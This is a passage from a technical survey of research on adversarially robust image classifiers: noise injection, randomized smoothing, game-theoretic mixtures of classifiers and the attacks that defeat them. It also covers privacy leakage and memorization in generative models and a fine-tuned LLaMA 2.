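| Gaussian (0.01) | 95.4 | 19.3 | 29.4 | 40.8 |
| Gaussian (0.5) | 82.4 | 44.8 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| Laplace (0.5) | 84.6 | 46.4 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

The heavier noise reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 11 to 13 percentage points. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 79% with very light Gaussian noise to 55% at standard deviation 0.5.

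The paper also compared noise with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a network with Gaussian noise of 0.32 had about the same ordinary accuracy as an adversarially trained one (87.6% against 87.3%) and higher accuracy under the PGD attack (56.6% against 45.6%). On ImageNet, a network with Gaussian noise of 0.1 was more accurate than an adversarially trained one under the Carlini–Wagner attack (30.1% against 10%) but less accurate under PGD (6.1% against 23.9%). Its ordinary accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 80% for the undefended network.

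The CIFAR-10 advantage over adversarial training may not last under stronger attacks. Pinot and colleagues acknowledged that averaging over many more draws would weaken their results. With Gaussian noise of 0.32, accuracy under PGD also fell from 72% after 10 steps to 64.1% after 15 and 56.6% after 20, so the attack was still improving when they stopped it. These accuracies are experimental results about particular attacks, and the theorem adds little support. PGD could change each number by 0.06, which allows a total length of about 3.3, and at that length the guarantee is practically empty even with noise of 0.5.

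### The journal version and randomized smoothing

A longer treatment appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2022. Its preprint, *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021), added a simpler bound based on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If an allowed change moves the output distribution by at most ε in total variation, the adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary risk by at most ε. This bound has no entropy term and goes to zero when the attacker changes nothing.

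For Gaussian noise, they also calculated the exact total variation between the two clouds, which is 2Φ(‖τ‖ / 2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. In the example with σ = 0.5, this lowers the limit from 0.25 to 0.20 for a change of length 0.25, and from 0.5 to 0.38 for a change of length 0.5. Subtracting 38 percentage points from the ordinary accuracy of about 82% leaves roughly 44%, close to the 45% they reported as guaranteed on CIFAR-10 at that length. They considered the guarantees insufficient for changes longer than 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100.

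The journal version also examines how well a robust randomized classifier does on images outside its training set. The bound on the difference between training error and expected error grows with √(NK/n), where n is the number of training images, K the number of labels and N the number of balls of radius α needed to cover the training images. The bound is useful when many images lie close together, because N is then small. If every image needs its own ball, N equals n and the bound exceeds 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can never be above 1. The authors acknowledged that in the worst case N grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, and left a tighter bound for high-dimensional images as an open problem.

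Randomized smoothing uses the same noise differently, by running the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common label. If the label probabilities were known exactly, the smoothed classifier would be deterministic. The defender can also compute a certificate for each image, which is a distance within which no change can alter the label. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample, which takes many runs of the network and leaves a small chance of error.

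Pinot and colleagues showed how the two are related. If a change to the input moves every label's probability by at most ε, and the most likely label leads the next by more than 2ε, that label remains the most likely. For example, if σ = 0.5 and the two most likely labels have probabilities 0.8 and 0.1, the lead of 0.7 allows an ε of up to 0.35. The exact formula then certifies the label against changes of length up to about 0.45. Smoothing certificates normally use a sharper statistical argument.

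The smoothed classifier's certificate shows whether the label on a particular photograph can change, but not whether the label is correct. The risk bound for the randomized classifier limits the average loss of accuracy over all photographs and gives no guarantee about any single answer. The randomized classifier runs the network only once for each answer, but a user who submits the same photograph twice may get two different labels.

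### Privacy in generative models

Atif has since returned to privacy, this time for models that produce new data. In 2025, Ilana Sebag, Atif and colleagues published *Differentially Private Gradient Flow based on the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The article, which began as a 2023 preprint, is about generating data under differential privacy. A gradient flow gradually moves a set of random points so that their distribution comes to resemble that of the real data. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far apart the two distributions still are. It is computed by projecting both onto many lines and measuring how far one distribution would have to move along each line to match the other.

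In *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Savine (2025) studied what a language model retains from sensitive documents. Atif was one of three supervisors of the project, which Savine submitted in September 2024. Savine fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 on PHEE, a dataset of reports about the adverse effects of drugs, and tested the model in two ways. In one test, an attacker tries to tell which texts were in the training data. In the other, the model has to complete a training text from its first half.

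The training method was LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of its matrices. The rank of the correction sets its size. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the matrix. Savine found that higher ranks led to more memorization, but the effect levelled off. Memorization was also greater when LoRA adjusted the attention mechanism's "value" and "output" matrices, which pass on the content of earlier words, than when it adjusted the "query" and "key" matrices, which determine which earlier words are used.

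The trained model also memorized more of the texts that it found easy to predict. That correlation is hard to interpret, because memorizing a text may be what made it easy to predict. Comparing the model with one trained without the text would separate the two explanations.

In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) asked whether two kinds of image generator leak equally under the same privacy budget. In a membership inference attack (MIA), an attacker tries to find out whether a particular image was in the training data. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the rate of correct "yes" answers minus the rate of false ones. Differential privacy limits this advantage to at most 0.46 when ε = 1 and δ = 0, but two models can leak different amounts within the same limit.

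A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator sees real data, so only its training needs privacy noise. A diffusion model learns to remove many levels of noise from real images. Its usual training objective weights the lowest levels heavily. With typical settings, the weight is 8 at a noise level of 0.5 and about 400 at 0.05. Small changes in the model can therefore have large effects on the loss, which makes the model more sensitive to any one training image.

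Sebag and colleagues turned this into an upper bound on the attacker's advantage, and the bound is higher for diffusion models. A higher upper bound does not prove that a model leaks more, so their experiments are better evidence for the comparison. They trained several models of each kind with the same privacy method and budget, and prepared the attacks on "shadow" models whose training data they knew. The diffusion models consistently leaked more about who was in the training data, although they usually produce better images.

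## Attacker and classifier as players in a game

The guarantees for noisy classifiers cover only small changes and do not show how well the best possible defence could do. From 2020, Atif and his co-authors used game theory to study that question. The defender picks a classifier, and the attacker alters each input within a set limit. The game is zero-sum, so each extra mistake by the classifier is a gain for the attacker and an equal loss for the defender.

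A player who always does the same thing has a pure strategy, and a player who draws at random from several options has a mixed strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same.

Suppose the defender has two classifiers and the attacker has two ways to alter a photograph:

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | wrong | right |
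| Classifier 2 | right | wrong |

A defender who always uses classifier 1 loses to A, and one who always uses classifier 2 loses to B. But if the defender tosses a coin to choose the classifier for each photograph, and the attacker cannot see the result, either perturbation works only half the time. The attacker should toss a coin too, because a defender who expected A every time would always use classifier 2. The two coin tosses form a mixed Nash equilibrium, and this game has no pure one.

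If a third perturbation, C, fools both classifiers, the attacker can use it every time and always win, so the coin no longer helps the defender. The value of a mixture therefore depends on how often its members share a weakness. Neural networks often share weaknesses, since an attack built for one tends to work on others.

### An attacker who pays for each attack

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues studied this game with two labels and a very large choice of classifiers. Their attacker knows the classifier and the data distribution. The attacker's score is the classifier's error rate minus λ times a penalty, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The penalty is either the share of inputs the attacker changes or the average size of the changes.

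Without a penalty, the attacker loses nothing by making useless changes, which can produce a trivial equilibrium. For example, if two classes follow mirror-image bell curves, the attacker can push every input towards the boundary between them, and the defender's best boundary stays where it was.

The penalty rules out any pure equilibrium. Suppose a classifier labels everything left of a boundary "cat" and everything right of it "dog". An attacker who is penalized for each change leaves alone the pictures too far from the boundary to flip, and moves the nearby ones across. The strip just left of the boundary now holds dogs and no cats, so the defender should relabel it "dog". The old attack is then no longer the best one, so the attacker changes it. Adversarial training has the same difficulty, because once a network has learned to resist one attack, a different attack becomes the worst one.

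Pinot and colleagues then proved that mixing classifiers helps in this game. They took any classifier h₁ and mixed it with h₂, the best response to the optimal attack on h₁. When the attacker is penalised for the share of inputs it changes, the mixture has a lower penalised risk than h₁ alone if its weight on h₁ exceeds both λ and 1 − λ. They proved a similar result for the other penalty.

With λ = 0.2, changing how h₁ classifies a picture near h₁'s boundary earns the attacker 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the defender uses h₁ only 90% of the time and h₂ the rest, the same move earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A move that fools only h₂ would earn 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the attacker doesn't make it. The defender benefits because the attacker incurs the full penalty for an attack that works only some of the time. Most tests of robustness impose no such penalty. The theorem also assumes that the attacker does not randomize.

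### Boosted adversarial training

Their training method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), takes the same approach. The developer trains a first network by adversarial training, generates adversarial examples against it, and trains a second network normally on those examples. For each query, the program uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

The 2020 paper reported these percentages of correct answers:

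| | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83 | 42 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, BAT mixture | 80 | 55 | 53 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 58 | 26 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100, BAT mixture | 56 | 40 | 38 |

PGD could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels on the 256-level brightness scale, and the Carlini–Wagner changes had a length of at most 0.8. The authors sensibly ran both attacks for 100 steps, five times as many as in training, and averaged exactly over the two networks instead of estimating the average from random draws. They also warned that the method had no certified accuracy and that better attacks always turn up.

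Two years later, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) introduced a better attack. It found that averaging weakens PGD adapted to a mixture, because the attack follows the gradient of the average loss, and that direction may not work against any of the networks. Suppose the attacker can move a photograph by at most 1, and that a step of 0.8 upwards fools one network while a step of 0.8 to the right fools the other. The average gradient can point diagonally, and a diagonal step of length 1 moves only 0.71 in each direction, so it fools neither network. The test then counts the photograph as safe, although a step straight up would fool the mixture half the time.

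Their attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. It steps towards each network's nearest decision boundary and keeps the step if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers with two labels, they proved that ARC finds a successful change whenever one exists, provided every classifier gets the original input right. They also proved that adapted PGD has no such guarantee.

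Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own BAT mixtures and measured the following percentage accuracies in 2022. The attacker could change each pixel value by 8 steps, or 4 on ImageNet. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture, adapted PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
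| ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

Under ARC, every mixture did worse than the single network it was meant to improve on. The same happened with all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10. Among the weights tested for one CIFAR-10 mixture, the most robust setting never used the second network. The 2020 claim that BAT mixtures are much more robust than adversarial training therefore does not hold up. The theorem is unaffected, because it concerns an attacker who incurs a penalty for perturbing inputs and a second classifier that is an exact best response.

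### When two networks are better than one

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their adversarial risks. Let p be the share of inputs that resemble the first toy game, where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. An even mixture has adversarial risk

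(η₁ + η₂ − p) / 2.

This risk is lower than that of the better classifier exactly when p > |η₁ − η₂|. The risk changes linearly as the weight moves from one half towards 0 or 1, so the best choice is always an even split or a single classifier.

BAT fails this test badly. Its second network is trained only on attacks against the first, and an attacker can fool it on practically every image, so η₂ = 1. The single CIFAR-10 network in the table above has η₁ = 0.543. For the mixture to help, p would have to exceed 0.457. This means that on more than 84% of the images where an attacker can fool the first network, no single change could fool both. That is implausible, because attacks transfer easily between networks.

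The formula also implies that mixing two equally robust networks can at best halve their risk. Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed a training method, BARRE, and reported in 2023 that its mixtures were about as robust as adversarial training and as MRBoost, a method that combines the outputs of several networks. The mixtures needed less computation than MRBoost because they run only one network for each answer. MRBoost runs every network and needed about four times as much computation as a single network.

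### Equilibria when both sides randomize

The 2020 paper left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players can randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) answered the question for an attacker who faces no penalty. Atif co-authored both papers, which appeared at ICML.

They described the attacker's move as a choice of a new data distribution Q, in which no input has moved by more than the limit and every label stays the same. The defender chooses a distribution μ over classifiers. They proved that

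inf over μ of max over Q of E[loss] = max over Q of inf over μ of E[loss].

"Inf" is short for infimum, the lowest value the defender can reach or approach. On the left, the attacker moves second and knows the mixture. On the right, the attacker commits first, without seeing the classifier. The two sides are equal, so moving second gives no advantage once both players may randomize. The game therefore always has approximate equilibria, in which the defender's risk is as close to the best possible as one likes. An exact equilibrium exists under further conditions, for instance if the defender mixes a finite set of classifiers.

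The paper's example places data at three positions on a line. Half the points lie at 0 and have the label −1. The rest are split equally between −1 and 1 and have the label +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. Classifier f₁ outputs +1 only for points left of −0.5, and f₂ outputs +1 only for points right of 0.5.

Each classifier alone misclassifies a quarter of the data without an attack and all of it under attack. An even mixture of the two lowers the adversarial risk to 3/4. The attacker can move the points at 0 left or right, but either move fools only one classifier, so the mixture still classifies these points correctly half the time. Mixing doesn't help with the outer points, because moving them to 0 fools both classifiers. The example thus contains both versions of the toy game.

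Meunier and colleagues also gave algorithms for finding the best weights for a fixed set of L classifiers. Finding the worst attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. Their first algorithm therefore assumes access to an attack that is accurate to within δ. After T steps, the mixture's risk is within

2δ + 2M√(L/T)

of the best possible, where M is the largest possible loss. With ten classifiers and M = 1, it takes 4,000 steps to bring the second term down to 0.1. A second algorithm needs no such attack. It replaces the worst change with a smooth average over randomly sampled ones, which gives more weight to the more harmful changes.

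On artificial data in two dimensions, a mixture of ten linear classifiers was more robust than the best single one once the attacker's limit exceeded 2. On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained up to four networks against attacks on the whole mixture and reported an improvement of slightly more than 1% over adversarial training. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took twelve times as long. The researchers kept the better of two runs for each setting and acknowledged that it was hard to draw precise conclusions. They tested the mixtures with attacks adapted from PGD, so a gain this small might disappear under a stronger attack.

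Limiting the players' options reduces the computation needed to approximate an equilibrium. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) builds a finite table of known attacks and defences, much like the one at the start of this section, and solves it by linear programming. The solution protects the defender only against the attacks in the table.

### When a deterministic classifier does as well

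An equilibrium in mixed strategies does not imply that mixing beats the best deterministic classifier. In the three-point example, no attack can change the output of a classifier that always answers −1, so its adversarial risk is 1/2, lower than the mixture's 3/4.

This is an instance of a general result. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) showed that for every randomized binary classifier, some deterministic one is at least as robust. The deterministic classifier answers +1 wherever the randomized one would do so with a probability above a chosen threshold. Most of the team was at LAMSADE, and it included Meunier but not Atif.

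In the example, the mixture predicts +1 with probability 1/2 on the outer parts of the line and never in the middle. A threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier that predicts +1 on both outer parts and has adversarial risk 1, while a threshold of 1/2 or more gives one that always predicts −1 and has risk 1/2. The average risk over all thresholds is 3/4, which equals the mixture's risk. In general, the mixture's risk is at least this average, so some threshold does at least as well as the mixture.

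The result applies to both kinds of randomness that Atif and his co-authors had studied. When there are two labels, some weighted vote among the networks in a mixture is at least as robust as the mixture itself. For any classifier that adds noise to its input, some version of randomized smoothing does at least as well, though its threshold may differ from one half. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) also gives a general way to remove the randomness from noise-adding classifiers while keeping their performance.

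The 2020 and 2021 theorems are compatible with this result, but they prove less than the papers' language suggests. A mixture can beat every deterministic classifier when the attacker is penalized for each attempt. It can also beat every member of a limited family, such as the networks a developer has already trained. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues gave an extreme case in which every linear classifier in a family has adversarial risk 1 and a mixture of them all has risk 0. But randomness is unnecessary if attacks carry no penalty, there are two labels, and the defender may use any classifier. In practice, the defender may still prefer a mixture to a vote, which has to run every network.

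CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so the threshold result does not cover it. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut, Pinot and colleagues (2025) studied classification with more than two labels in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. In one of their examples, five equally common points form a ring, and each has its own label. The attacker can move any two neighbours to the same place, but not two points that aren't neighbours. Where two neighbours can meet, a deterministic classifier has to choose one of their labels and leave the other point unprotected. It can protect at most two of the five points, so its adversarial risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can choose each of the two labels half the time, which protects every point half the time and lowers the risk to 1/2.

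The same paper constructs cases in which the advantage comes close to 1/2, and shows that randomness can help only if the data contain certain structures, such as a ring of more than three points. Even then, an advantage is not guaranteed. In a ring of four, a deterministic classifier can already protect two points, which is as good as the randomized one. The paper's distributions are constructed, and it remains unclear how often photographs have these structures.

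A mixture with low adversarial risk could still be a poor choice in practice for a login system that allows repeated attempts. Adversarial risk measures the chance of error on a single query, but an attacker who can submit the same altered photograph repeatedly may need only one mistake. If the classifier is right half the time, five independent attempts produce at least one mistake with probability 97%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues noted that other researchers had studied this kind of attacker, but considered only the average error themselves.

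As of 2025, the theory supports randomized defences in particular circumstances, and the experiments give little reason to expect them to be much more robust than good deterministic ones. Their clearest practical advantage, which Dbouk and Shanbhag reported in 2023, is that they achieve similar robustness with less computation.

### Training losses and certificates

Two papers that Atif co-wrote in 2022 concern how to train and certify robust classifiers. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly because it jumps as a network changes, so developers minimise a smoother loss instead. A loss is consistent if minimising it also minimises the number of mistakes. For ordinary classification, common convex losses such as the logistic loss are consistent. They depend on the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence in the right answer.

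*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proves that no convex margin loss is consistent under attack. Consider an image that has either of two labels with equal probability. A classifier that gives the same label to this image and all nearby ones is wrong half the time, whatever the attacker does. A convex loss is lowest when the classifier's score is zero, and almost as low when the score varies slightly above and below zero near the image. In the second case, the attacker can choose a change that gives the score the wrong sign for either label, and the error rate rises to 1. Training could therefore bring the loss close to its minimum and still leave the adversarial risk far above the lowest possible. The paper also distinguishes consistency from calibration, a similar condition that applies to one input at a time. Under attack, calibration is necessary for consistency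 but not sufficient.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) addresses why smoothing certificates can become very conservative for images with many pixels. The usual certificate relies only on how often the noisy classifier gives each label. Many differently shaped decision boundaries produce the same frequencies, so the certificate must hold for the worst shape, which for Gaussian noise is a flat boundary. The paper argues that the limit comes from this lack of information, not from smoothing itself. Testing the classifier with several kinds of noise reveals more about the boundary and can, in theory, bring the certificate as close as desired to the best one, though it would take more computation.

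### Data that respond to the classifier

A classifier can change the inputs it receives even when nobody is attacking it. If a bank uses a model to approve loans, applicants may adjust what they report, and the model then receives data that differ from its training data. Researchers call this performative distribution shift.

In *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024), Cyffers, Atif and colleagues represented the change in data caused by deploying a model as a map that moves each data point by an amount that depends on the model. The developer needs to know this map but not the full distribution of the data. The performative risk is the model's error on the data that result from its deployment. Cyffers and colleagues proved that this risk is convex for a class of shifts that depend linearly on the model's parameters, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

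Their condition is that deploying a more accurate model must make classification harder, which restricts the direction of the shift but not its strength. Minimising the performative risk then becomes a min-max problem, as in the adversarial game. The developer chooses a model to minimise the error, and the shift in the data acts like an opponent who tries to increase it.
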